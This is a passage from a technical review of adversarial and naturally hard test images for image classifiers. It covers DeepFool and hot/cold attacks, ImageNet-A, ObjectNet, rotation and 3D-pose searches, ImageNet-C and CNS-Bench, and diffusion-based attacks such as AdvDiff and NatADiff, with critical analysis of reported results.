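*DeepFool*, a rival method from a few months earlier, also looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, but it recomputes the gradients at each step. For each wrong class, it estimates the distance to the decision boundary from the gap between that class's score and the original class's score, and from the gradient of that gap. It then steps towards the closest boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) fine-tuned a network on the resulting images, then repeated the experiment with every change multiplied by 2 and by 3. The networks trained on the magnified changes were less robust, which seems to conflict with the result above.

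Their explanation is that a large enough change can turn a handwritten 1 into a real 7, so keeping the old label teaches the network a mistake. Both results can be right, because a factor of 2 or 3 is far larger than 1.05. Both suggest that the pictures help up to some distance and start to do harm beyond it. Neither group tested the range between 1.10 and 2.

The 340,000 training images in the original experiment kept the labels of the digits they came from, so some labels may have been wrong even without scaling. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks with BANG*, ran the hot/cold method on ordinarily trained LeNets, targeting only the closest wrong class. It succeeded on more than 99% of the digits that the networks had classified correctly, but the average PASS was about 0.75, and the most heavily changed pixel moved by about 122 out of 255 on average.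 Changes that large are plainly visible. Some of the digits may still have been readable, but neither paper reports that anyone checked.

### Old attacks on new networks

Rozsa and colleagues made all their altered test digits with the three original networks. A digit made with one network often failed to fool the other two, which is why the original networks' error rate on this set was 64.21% and not 100%. The test digits stayed the same after retraining moved the networks' decision boundaries, so the 14.85% measures how well the retrained networks handle attacks on the original ones. An attacker targeting a retrained network would compute new gradients and run the search again.

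*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a search for a single pattern that fools a network on most images. The researchers fine-tuned a network on pictures with such patterns added, computed new patterns for the retrained network and fine-tuned it again. A new pattern computed after that still fooled the network on 80.0% of images. A test that used only the old patterns could have missed this weakness.

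Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that training on unmagnified DeepFool images helped even when they attacked the networks anew after each round of fine-tuning. It raised the average size of the change needed to fool their MNIST networks by about 50%. They also found that measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. When they retrained a CIFAR-10 network on fast gradient sign images, testing it with the fast gradient sign method exaggerated the improvement and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

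Rozsa and colleagues' results table also includes a row with an error of 0.782% on ordinary digits and 17.9% on adversarial ones, but this row is not comparable with the others. The figures come from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who trained a different and larger kind of network and regenerated the adversarial images throughout training. Their 17.9% is the error on new fast gradient sign attacks made against the trained network. The error on images made with the original network was 19.6%, so the old attacks were slightly harder. This offers little reassurance about the network's robustness, because the fast gradient sign method takes only one step and is a weak attack.

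Goodfellow and colleagues had also tried training with the scaled raw gradient, the idea behind fast gradient value, but it improved accuracy much less than the sign version did. Rozsa and colleagues found the reverse. The two groups used different networks and training procedures, and the fast gradient sign networks in the later experiment varied so much (± 0.122) that it is unclear whether they did better or worse on ordinary digits.

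### What the ImageNet experiment added

For ImageNet, Rozsa and colleagues fine-tuned an existing GoogLeNet. They took 15 correctly classified photographs from each of the 1,000 classes and altered each one toward each of its 20 most similar classes, which produced 300,000 images. They kept about 250,000 with a PASS above 0.99 and mixed them with the 1.28 million original training images. After 500,000 iterations, the network's error on the ImageNet validation set was 30.552%, and its top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct class was not among its top five answers, was 10.604%.

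The filter is hard to reconcile with the digit experiment, where the images with the highest PASS scores were the worst for training. Good thresholds may well differ between digits and photographs, but a PASS above 0.99 allows only changes that are hard to see. The goldfish that GoogLeNet classified as a mud turtle, one of the paper's own examples of a successful adversarial image, has a PASS of 0.986 and would have failed the filter. Rozsa and colleagues also don't mention scaling past the boundary when they describe this experiment, so the 250,000 images they call hard positives are close to ordinary adversarial examples.

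The reported drop in error for each added picture, 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ percent, is too large by a factor of 100. Multiplied by 250,000 pictures, it comes to more than 50 percentage points, but the network's error was only about 31% to begin with. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016), by members of the same group, lists a starting error of 31.070% and a top-5 error of 10.856% for this GoogLeNet, also measured on the central part of each photograph. The real gains were therefore 0.518 and 0.252 percentage points. Dividing 0.518 by 250,000 gives 2.07 × 10⁻⁶ percentage points per picture.

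Rozsa and colleagues then compare their top-5 gain per picture with the gain from using 10 or 144 crops of each photograph, and conclude that hard positives are the more efficient addition to a training set. The crop figures contain the same factor of 100, so that slip cancels out, but the comparison still fails because the crops were used in testing, not training. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), which introduced GoogLeNet, explains that the network averages its predictions over several crops of each test photograph, which lowers the top-5 error from 10.07% to 9.15% with 10 crops or 7.89% with 144. Rozsa and colleagues' crop figures match those reductions divided by 10 or 144 times the 1.2 million training photographs, as if the crops had been added to the training set.

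The remaining improvement is half a percentage point, after about 25 more passes through the data. No comparison network had the same extra training without the altered pictures. The paper's summary says that hard positives improved the robustness of both LeNet and GoogLeNet, but for GoogLeNet the paper reports only errors on ordinary photographs.

Hot/cold pictures are also hard mainly for the network that produced them. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* generated nearest-mistake pictures for eight ImageNet networks, with the closest wrong class as the target. The method succeeded on nearly every photograph, but the highest transfer rate between any two networks was 9.99%, from ResNet-152 to the much less accurate AlexNet. Pictures scaled past the boundary might transfer better, since stronger changes tended to transfer better in that study, but the paper did not test them.

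### Later work on attack directions

Several later methods also targeted chosen classes, but did so to make stronger attacks within a norm bound. MultiTargeted, introduced by Gowal and colleagues, runs PGD once for each wrong class to increase that class's score minus the correct class's score. It replaces the hot/cold weights with +1 for the wrong class and −1 for the correct one, and takes many short steps instead of using a single gradient and line search.

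Gowal and colleagues use a small example to show why it helps to target each wrong class separately. Suppose that two wrong classes lie in opposite directions, but only one is close enough to reach within the bound. An ordinary attack moves towards whichever wrong class scores higher at its random starting point, and for half of the starting points that is the class it can't reach. With two tries, it succeeds 75% of the time, whereas trying each class once always succeeds. They prove the same for any linear classifier, provided that the attack tries every wrong class and the set of permitted changes is convex. For deep networks, they can construct cases in which the ordinary attack does better.

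Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, replaced the hot/cold list with random weights between −1 and 1, one for each class. Their method takes two steps in the resulting direction and starts an ordinary attack from there. Unlike Rozsa and colleagues, they also measured diversity directly, as the average distance between the lists of class scores at different starting points. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this distance was 6.41 with their method and 0.38 with random noise added to the pixels.

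On that network, one of those trained by Mądry and colleagues, the more varied starts found mistakes on only about two more pictures in every hundred, all within the same small distance of the original photographs. PGD with 20 random starts left the network's accuracy at 46.06%. The more varied starts lowered it to 44.45%, or 44.00% after tuning, and MultiTargeted lowered it to 44.03% with about 50 times as much computation.

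Varied directions have helped attackers more when they cannot see inside the classifier they are attacking. Tashiro and colleagues computed their directions on other ImageNet networks and needed less than half as many queries to fool a ResNet-50. The substitute networks had to be trained, since networks with random parameters produced no useful variety. *GuidedRay* (2026) deals with a harder case, in which the attacker sees only the predicted label and wants a particular wrong answer. It builds candidate directions from images that the classifier already assigns to the target class and selects a varied set of them. According to the paper, varied directions may not help if they lose their connection to the target class.

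Rozsa, Günther and Boult extended the hot/cold method in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*. They chose a target for any layer of the network, such as the internal representation of another person's face, and changed the picture in small steps until its representation at that layer matched the target. This allows billions of targets for each picture, but every result is still the original photograph with a pattern added. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) represents a subject by a distribution of images instead of a single original and draws misclassified pictures from it, so the pose, viewpoint and background can all change. For example, a picture drawn for the goldfish could show the same fish from the front in a different tank.

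## Finding hard positives in real photographs and simple transformations

A camera is very unlikely to produce the noise that a gradient attack computes, so researchers have also looked for hard positives that could turn up in ordinary use. They have collected real photographs that classifiers get wrong. They have also applied everyday changes, such as a camera tilt or fog, to correctly labelled pictures and searched for settings that make a classifier fail.

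### ImageNet-A: keeping the photographs that fool a network

Hendrycks and colleagues collected 7,500 natural adversarial examples into a test set called ImageNet-A. The photographs come from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They chose classes for which any confusion would be a serious mistake, like taking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a minor one, like taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They downloaded photographs that users had tagged with the class names, mostly from the wildlife site iNaturalist and from Flickr.

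They then ran ten crops of each photograph through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network. They deleted the photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. Some mistakes were far more common than others, so they kept at most 15 photographs for each pairing of true class and wrong answer. Finally, they checked the shortlist by eye and picked clear pictures that showed only one of the classes.

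For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs. The networks failed on 8,925 of them, and the cap reduced these to 1,452. The researchers picked 80, though they say they could have picked hundreds more with more time. Checking by eye matters because a photograph with the wrong tag passes the filter whenever the networks label it correctly. The team estimates that the graduate students who did this work were right on about 90% of ImageNet-A.

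*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes the filter as also deleting photographs that the network misclassified with low confidence. In the original account, however, the limit applies to the probability of the correct class, so a photograph could stay in the set even if the network gave no class a high probability.

Ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on normal ImageNet pictures of these 200 classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, list much lower scores on ImageNet-A:

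| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

These scores are out of date, because they come from networks from 2021 and earlier that were trained only on ImageNet. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, note that CLIP, which has a far larger and more varied training set, does much better on several variants of ImageNet than smaller-scale models that match it on ordinary test pictures. Newer scores should also be read with some care, because the web pictures used to train a model may include test photographs that came from Flickr or iNaturalist.

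Hendrycks and colleagues looked at tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described some patterns behind the networks' mistakes. The networks associated snow with shovels, wood with nails and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. They also confused tricycles with circles and digital clocks with keyboards. One network classified a picture as a banana with high confidence, but classified it correctly after the researchers changed its colours. The researchers formed these impressions by browsing and didn't count how often each pattern occurred, so we can't tell which one causes the most errors.

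### The bias from filtering against one network

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, so another network's score on it depends partly on how many mistakes that network shares with ResNet-50. Suppose a pool has 1,000 photographs and ResNet-50 misclassifies 200 of them. Network A misclassifies the same 200. Network B also misclassifies 200, but only 100 of them are photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Both networks are 80% accurate on the whole pool. On the filtered set of 200, however, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, because the set excludes the other 100 photographs that B gets wrong.

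ImageNet-A was filtered to keep images that ResNet-50 misclassifies, so a high score can mean that a network makes fewer mistakes than ResNet-50, or only that it makes different ones. Hendrycks and colleagues interpret the better scores of Res2Net and DeiT as a sign that design matters more than extra data. Some of the gain may instead come from how much these designs differ from ResNet-50.

The scores of DenseNet-121 suggest that this bias doesn't fully explain the low accuracy on ImageNet-A. DenseNet-121 has a different design from ResNet-50 and is only slightly less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, yet it scores 2.16% on ImageNet-A and ResNet-50 scores 2.17%. If the photographs were hard only for ResNets, DenseNet-121 should have done much better. Many of these mistakes are therefore common to the networks of that period, but ImageNet-A still can't fairly rank two later designs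 if one is more like ResNet-50 than the other.

The filter also prevents ImageNet-A from measuring how often classifiers fail in everyday use, because it keeps only the hardest photographs. The cap of 15 then makes rare mistakes look as common as frequent ones.

### ObjectNet: photographs taken to order

Most image datasets come from pictures that people chose to share online, which tend to show a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) instead paid workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to photograph objects at home in less typical arrangements. They did not use a classifier to filter the photos.

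A worker picked an object from a short list of names, without seeing an example picture that might influence the choice. The software then chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations at random. An animated box on the worker's phone showed how to turn the object, and an outline of the box stayed on the camera screen while the worker lined up the shot. Workers could usually match the requested rotation to within about 20 degrees.

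The finished set covers 313 classes, with about 160 photographs per class on average. There are 600 combinations of room, angle and rotation, so a typical class can cover little more than a quarter of them. The random choices weaken the links between objects and their usual settings but don't remove them all. For example, some objects are easier to turn than others, and workers held some kinds of object more often.

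The team tested six classifiers published between 2012 and 2018 on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Performance dropped by 40–45% compared with ImageNet. The newer classifiers did better on both sets, but the gap stayed large. ObjectNet is easier than ImageNet in some respects, because its objects are mostly centred and rarely hidden behind anything. This makes the unusual rooms, angles and rotations a more likely cause of the drop. Moayeri and colleagues later ran five tests, one of them on ObjectNet, and found that adversarially trained classifiers relied more on backgrounds than ordinary ones did.

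The labels here have a different weakness from those in ImageNet-A. The worker knew what the object was, so the class is nearly certain once somebody has checked that the worker followed the instructions. But the checkers were told to be permissive, to avoid favouring pictures that are easy for people, and Barbu and colleagues say that a small percentage of the viewpoints, rotations and objects are difficult for humans too. If nobody can tell what a photograph of a teapot from directly below shows, it is not a hard positive, even if the label "teapot" is correct.

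The team discarded about 48% of the 95,824 submitted photographs. In 23% of submissions, workers had photographed a screen instead of a real object, and another 20% came from places where many workers shared the same backgrounds. The team also added a red border, one pixel wide, to each published photograph. Testers have to remove the border before using the photographs, but it lets anyone check whether a training set contains copies of them.

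### Rotating and shifting a photograph

Collecting photographs doesn't show what would have happened if the same object had been turned slightly. A search over a family of changes can, because it starts from one picture and varies only a few numbers. Engstrom and colleagues used three: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre of the picture, moves to

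u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the picture's width, or 24 pixels for ImageNet. They chose this range to keep the result visually similar to the original, relying on their own judgement rather than asking viewers.

They compared three ways of searching the range. Grid search tries 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, or 775 versions of every picture. Worst-of-10 tries ten random settings and keeps the one with the highest loss. The gradient search takes 200 steps of projected gradient descent, changing the angle and the two shifts instead of the pixels. For comparison, they also applied a single random setting to each picture.

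| Accuracy of ordinary networks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random setting | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient search | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid search | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

The gradient search took 200 steps with full access to the network, but it was barely better than one random setting on ImageNet and slightly worse on CIFAR-10. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. The angles that fool a network are also scattered, so it may misclassify an image at one angle, classify it correctly a little further on, and then misclassify it again. By contrast, Mądry and colleagues found that when PGD searched for pixel noise, it reached similar losses from almost any starting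 point.

Rotation can push part of an object out of the frame, so the network might fail because important content is missing. To test this, the researchers put the images on a larger black canvas, where nothing gets cut off, and trained networks on these padded images. Grid search still reduced ImageNet accuracy from 73.60% to 15.38%, so lost content can't be the main reason for the failures.

### Turning an object in three dimensions

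Rotating a photograph can't reveal a side of the object that the camera didn't capture, such as the underside of a bus. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used a renderer (a program that draws 3D models as pictures) with detailed models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street furniture. They varied six numbers, three for the object's rotation and three for its position. The background was a plain colour, so Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, had to recognize the object without clues from its surroundings.

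They first checked that the classifier could recognise computer-drawn objects. In common poses, it labelled 83.23% of the pictures correctly, compared with 77.45% for real ImageNet photographs. They then drew each object in random poses, with any rotation and its centre anywhere in view. Median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%.

This doesn't mean that 97% of poses produce hard positives. The researchers didn't limit the random poses to ones in which people would still recognize the object, so some show vehicles that are very far away or so close that only a part is visible. They call classifying an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. In a more convincing experiment, they started from poses that the classifier got right and changed one pose parameter at a time. The smallest change that caused a mistake was typically about 8 degrees of pitch, 9 of roll or 10 of yaw. Someone who recognizes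 a fire engine would probably still recognize it when it tilts by 8 degrees.

The mistakes were also varied. Together, the 30 objects received 990 of the 1,000 possible labels, and the median object received 240 different wrong labels with a confidence of at least 0.7.

The reported transfer rates are less impressive when compared with the error rate on random poses. Of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence, AlexNet also got 99.9% wrong and ResNet-50 got 99.4% wrong. But in a separate experiment in the same paper, AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses of these objects, so choosing poses that had fooled Inception-v3 made almost no difference to AlexNet's error rate.

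Gradients did help when the goal was one particular wrong label. Most renderers don't provide gradients, so Alcorn and colleagues estimated the slope for each parameter w by drawing the object twice:

slope ≈ [L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)] / h, with h = 0.001

L is the loss for the target label. The researchers represented each angle by its sine and cosine, which made nine parameters and therefore 18 renderings per step. This search reached the target label in 92% of attempts, against 78% for random search. Searches using a renderer that supplies gradients reached it in only 32%, because those gradients were noisy, although the researchers warn that this figure is not directly comparable. The results may differ from those for flat rotations because every gradient search here began at the best of 300 random poses, which put it close to a good solution before its first step.

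### Weather, blur and noise at fixed strengths

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a dataset that applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation pictures, each at five strengths. The corruptions include random noise, motion blur, snow, fog, low contrast and heavy JPEG compression. Every classifier is tested on the same 75 versions of each picture, with no search for harder ones, so the score measures average rather than worst-case performance.

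The usual score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. To calculate it, researchers add up a network's error rates at the five strengths of each kind of damage, divide each sum by AlexNet's sum for the same damage, and average the 15 results. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, which means that it makes about three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it misclassifies 76.7% of the pictures.

A second score compares how much damage adds to a network's error with how much it adds to AlexNet's. If AlexNet's error under fog averaged 80%, a score of 76.7% for fog would put ResNet-50's error at about 61%. The two networks have errors of 43.5% and 23.9% on clean pictures, so fog would add 36.5 points to AlexNet's error and about 37.5 to ResNet-50's. ResNet-50's relative score would then be about 103%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Its actual average over the 15 kinds of damage is 105%. Hendrycks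 and Dietterich conclude that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet came mostly from better general accuracy, and almost none of it from better resistance to damage. The larger ResNeXt-101 did improve on this measure, with a relative score of 80.1%.

Each damaged picture keeps the label of the original. The researchers say the damage ranges from negligible to "pulverizing", and that fog often hides an object's class. Some errors at the highest strengths may therefore involve pictures that people couldn't label either, though this is much less likely at the lowest strengths.

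### The strength at which a classifier first fails

An average over five strengths can hide large differences. Li and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits at ten levels and compared networks trained in different ways. At level 4, ResNet-50 networks scored 97.4% with ordinary training and 97.8% with a method called spectral decoupling. At level 6, the scores were 54.8% and 76.5%. The networks that did best under mild noise were often significantly worse than others under strong noise, and the same happened with small colour photographs altered to look as if they were taken in poor light.

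Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, made strength the main subject of their test. Their benchmark covers 14 changes of weather or artistic style, such as snow that gradually builds up around an object. Simple filters can't draw this convincingly, so they used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, with a small add-on for each class and each change. The add-on has a dial s, and turning it up adds more snow while the object keeps roughly the same shape. For a picture X of class c, the failure point is

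the smallest s for which f(X(s)) ≠ c

Counting the failures at each strength of a change shows whether a classifier gets worse gradually or suddenly at a certain level. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking can depend on the kind of change and its strength. A company that expects only light snow might therefore choose a different classifier than a company that expects blizzards.

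A failure point records only the first mistake, and the classifier may recover at a higher strength. The scattered angles in the rotation experiments show this, as does a related test by Hendrycks and Dietterich. They gradually changed an object's size over more than 30 frames, and a ResNet-18 switched its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

Too much snow can also leave a picture that no longer shows its class. Dünkel and colleagues remove such pictures with a filter that combines four measures of similarity, two between the picture and a text description and two between the picture and its snow-free original. The filter removes a picture if two of the four measures flag it. On pictures that people had labelled, it caught 88% of those that had lost their class and wrongly removed 12% of the others. A simpler filter based only on text caught 90% but wrongly removed 36%.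 Many of the pictures it wrongly removed were hard to classify, so it made a ResNet-50 look more robust than it was.

### Realism, labels, control and cost

| Source | Realism | Basis for the label | What researchers control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unedited photographs | User's tag and a check by eye | Only which photographs to keep | About 1,000 downloads per dragonfly kept |
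| ObjectNet | Unedited photographs in staged poses | Worker chose the object | Room, camera angle, rotation | About 48 cents in wages per photograph kept |
| Rotation and shift | Photographs with black corners | Small range, assumed safe | Three numbers | About 36 network runs per extra failure |
| 3D pose | Computer drawings on a plain background | Known object, but no limit on pose | Six numbers | Buying and checking 3D models |
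| ImageNet-C | Photographs with simulated damage | Original label, assumed safe | Kind of damage, five strengths | One network run per picture |
| CNS-Bench | Generated pictures | Automatic filter | Kind of change, any strength | One add-on per class and change |

An ordinary ConvNeXt-L network gets about 73% of ObjectNet photographs wrong. Each failure cost roughly 66 cents, assuming the team paid for every submission at its estimates of 1.5 minutes per photograph and 10 dollars an hour. For rotations, worst-of-10 uses 1,000 network runs on 100 ImageNet photographs and causes about 28 additional mistakes. Grid search causes about 45, but needs roughly 1,740 runs for each one if it tries every setting.

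These costs are not directly comparable. The ObjectNet price covers only the workers who took the photographs. Checking each photograph by hand cost extra. Engstrom and colleagues report no such check of their rotated pictures. Paying several people to check each one would cost far more than the 36 network runs.

The search methods are better than collections of real photographs at finding why a classifier fails. If a classifier recognizes a bus and then fails when only the bus's pitch changes, the change in pitch caused the failure. An ImageNet-A photograph of a bus may combine an odd angle, bad light and a cluttered street, and we can't tell from the label alone which of them mattered. But a classifier that fails on a computer-generated image may not fail on a real photograph. To address this, Alcorn and colleagues searched the internet for real photographs of objects in unusual poses,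 such as an overturned school bus. They found some that the classifier got wrong and reproduced those poses with their 3D models.

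## Generating hard positives with image generators

An image generator can draw new pictures of a class, with new poses, backgrounds and lighting. Collections of real photographs contain only the failures that someone happened to photograph, and rotations or fog filters only vary existing pictures. To find hard positives, researchers commonly fix the class that the generator draws, such as "goldfish", and steer the generator until the classifier predicts a different class. The picture is a hard positive if it still shows a goldfish.

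The steering can spoil the result in two ways. It can turn the goldfish into something else, in which case the classifier's answer is right. It can also just add faint computed noise to an ordinary picture of a goldfish, which makes the result an adversarial example built from a generated picture.

### Searching the latent space of a GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained together. The generator turns a list of random numbers z, called the latent code, into a picture, and the discriminator learns to tell these pictures from real ones. In a class-conditional GAN, the generator also takes a class label y. Its picture g(z, y) should show class y for any z, and changing z gives a different picture of that class.

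Song, Kushman and colleagues trained GANs of this kind on handwritten digits, house numbers and faces. For each attack they started from a random code z⁰ and used gradients to find a nearby code that lowers a loss with three parts:

L = −log f(ỹ | g(z, y)) + λ₁ · average over i of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(y | g(z, y))

The first part is small when the attacked classifier f gives a high probability to a chosen wrong class ỹ. The second part penalizes any number in the code that moves more than ε from its starting value. This limit applies to the code, not the pixels, and is meant to keep the pictures varied, since without it the search might produce the same picture for a class every time. The third part uses a second classifier c, trained along with the GAN, to keep the picture in class y. This only helps if c and f make different mistakes, which the researchers assumed.

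Song and colleagues tested two certified defences, which are classifiers with a proven limit on how often small changes to an image can fool them. When an attacker may change each pixel of a digit by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, attacks provably succeed on at most 35.0% of digits for one defence and 5.8% for the other. For each defence, they generated 1,000 pictures of each digit that fooled it, and asked five people to label every picture. The majority chose the intended digit for 86.6% of the pictures that fooled the first defence and 88.8% of those that fooled the second.

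These percentages can't be compared directly with the certified bounds. Every picture in the test had already fooled the classifier, so they measure how often the intended label was still correct, not how often the search succeeded. The label was still correct for only about half of the 1s. As the researchers point out, the result doesn't break the defences, because the proofs cover noise added to existing digits and these digits were new. It was still an early demonstration that a proof about noise doesn't protect a classifier against newly generated digits.

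Most of these failures were also specific to one network. The researchers made pictures that fooled an adversarially trained digit classifier and kept the ones to which people gave the intended label. A ResNet trained without adversarial examples labelled 92.7% of them correctly, compared with 99.3% of normal test digits.

GANs were harder to steer on large photographs. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) explains that a GAN's generator learns to make pictures from random codes, not from codes that an attacker has changed by following a gradient. The generator is also very sensitive to its code, which has far fewer numbers than the picture. If an attacker requests a mushroom and searches for a code that pushes the classifier towards another class, the result may therefore be a distorted mushroom or a good picture of the other class. Both count towards the attack success rate unless somebody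 checks the pictures.

### How a diffusion model draws a picture

Most later methods use diffusion models, which draw a picture in many small steps. During training, a program takes a real picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise:

x_t = α(t) · x₀ + β(t) · noise

As t rises, the mixture x_t contains less of the picture and more noise. A network ε(x_t, t) learns to estimate that noise. To generate a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step.

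This process needs guidance to produce a particular class. In classifier guidance, a classifier evaluates the unfinished picture at each step, and the program adjusts the picture along the gradient that raises the probability of the wanted class. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that this classifier has to be trained on noisy pictures because the unfinished pictures it receives are noisy. Guidance makes the pictures more realistic but less varied.

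Classifier-free guidance doesn't need a separate classifier. The program runs the noise network twice, once with the class name and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε(x_t) + ω · [ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t)]

The number ω sets how strongly the class name affects the noise estimate. For example, if the estimate at one pixel is 0.5 without a class name and 0.4 with "goldfish", then with ω = 3 the program uses 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.2.

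### AdvDiff and hidden noise

AdvDiff uses classifier-free guidance to draw the true class and adds a gradient from the classifier under attack. After each ordinary step, it moves the picture towards a wrong class ỹ:

x*_{t−1} = x_{t−1} + σ_t² · s · ∇ log p_f(ỹ | x_{t−1})

Here p_f is the probability that the attacked classifier gives, s is the strength of the push, and σ_t is the amount of new noise added in that step. When the picture is finished, the program also computes its gradient, adds that to the starting noise and generates the picture again. Dai and colleagues report a success rate of 99.8% against an ordinary ResNet-50 and 92.4% against an adversarially trained one, both with full access to the network.

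Many of these successes may depend on faint noise. Collins and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model pulls the picture towards natural-looking pictures of the true class, while the classifier's gradient pulls it towards anything the classifier labels as the wrong class. An ordinary classifier responds to faint noise, so the easiest way to satisfy both is to add such noise to a normal picture. A classifier trained on noisy pictures is less sensitive to faint patterns, so its gradient is more likely to add features that people can see.

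Dai and colleagues report a structural similarity of 0.96 between their targeted pictures and the reference pictures. This number is hard to interpret because the same table gives AutoAttack only 0.21, which is strangely low for an attack that changed no colour value by more than 8/255. The transfer rates are easier to interpret. Targeted pictures made to fool ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 only 20.5% of the time and Inception-v3 only 14.9%. An untargeted version, which accepts any wrong class, reached 52.0% and 42.7% but changed the pictures more.

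Collins and colleagues also ran a more direct test, rebuilding AdvDiff's guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified. They then averaged ResNet-50's predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each picture, which usually removes the effect of noise that depends on exact pixel positions. The table includes their own method, NatADiff.

| Pictures made to fool ResNet-50 | Fooled it as generated | Fooled it after averaging over altered copies |
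|---|---|---|
| PGD noise on photographs | 99.4% | 14.5% |
| AdvDiff guidance, random wrong class | 99.6% | 35.2% |
| AdvDiff guidance, similar wrong class | 99.9% | 65.8% |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 96.9% | 85.7% |
| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 99.3% | 96.6% |

Almost two-thirds of the failures in the second row disappeared, so they probably came from noise. The NatADiff rows are less conclusive, because NatADiff itself uses altered copies while generating images, and an attacker can make noise that survives the alterations. In another test, the researchers added random noise to each picture and then cleaned it up with a diffusion model. The figure in the last row fell from 99.3% to 71.3%, so some NatADiff failures may depend on faint noise too.

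To limit how much the classifier's gradient degrades the picture, *DPAC* (2025) removes the part of the gradient that makes the picture more or less probable under the diffusion model. This should preserve image quality, but a realistic picture can still contain hidden noise.

### NatADiff step by step

NatADiff uses spurious features, which are common in real photographs that fool classifiers. Collins and colleagues give the example of a school bus beside snowbanks, which ResNet-50 labels as a snowplough. The gradient for "snowplough" is concentrated on the bus and the snow. NatADiff is therefore designed to generate an image of the true class with some visible features of a wrong class. One of the paper's examples is an image of a tiger intended to be misclassified as toilet paper.

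The first step is to estimate the clean picture. An off-the-shelf classifier has not learned to read half-finished, noisy drawings, so NatADiff rearranges the noise equation and gives the classifier its best guess at the finished picture:

x̂₀ = (x_t − β(t) · ε(x_t, t, y)) / α(t)

Dai and colleagues found that AdvDiff's guidance has little effect early in generation because the classifier receives the noisy image itself. NatADiff leaves the classifier out of the earliest steps, when even an estimate of the finished image would be poor.

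Next, the program makes several altered copies of the estimated picture and averages the classifier's scores over them. It computes the gradient of the log-probability of "toilet paper" from these averaged scores, then scales the gradient to length 1. A visible white roll raises the "toilet paper" score in every copy, while a noise pattern that works only at exact pixel positions adds little to the average.

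The generator also receives a prompt naming both classes, "toilet paper and tiger". The complete guidance formula is

−(1/β(t)) · [ ε(x_t) + ω(1 − μ) · v_y + μρ · v_both ] + s · ∇ log p(ỹ | x_t)

and its symbols mean the following:

- ε(x_t) is the noise estimate with no class name.
- v_y is the change in that estimate when the prompt names the true class, "tiger".
- v_both is the change when the prompt names both classes.
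- ω and ρ are the strengths of these two prompts.
- μ, between 0 and 1, shifts weight from the first prompt to the second.
- The last term is the gradient from the altered copies, with strength s, and ỹ is "toilet paper".
- β(t) is the noise level, and the minus sign is there because the program has to move away from the noise.

If ω and ρ were both 10, the usual setting of μ = 0.2 would give a weight of 8 to "tiger" and 2 to "toilet paper and tiger". With μ = 0, only the classifier's gradient would push the picture towards the wrong class.

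This pushing can damage the picture, so NatADiff uses time-travel sampling. After some steps, the program adds noise back to the picture and repeats the step, several times if necessary. Each repetition can repair damage before the program continues.

The last choice is which wrong class the classifier should predict. The targeted version picks one at random. The untargeted version uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to find the class whose name is most similar to that of the true class. A small visible change is more likely to make a tiger look like a similar animal than like toilet paper. But Collins and colleagues note that some of the resulting mistakes are subtle, such as confusing one dog breed with another, which ImageNet-A deliberately avoids.

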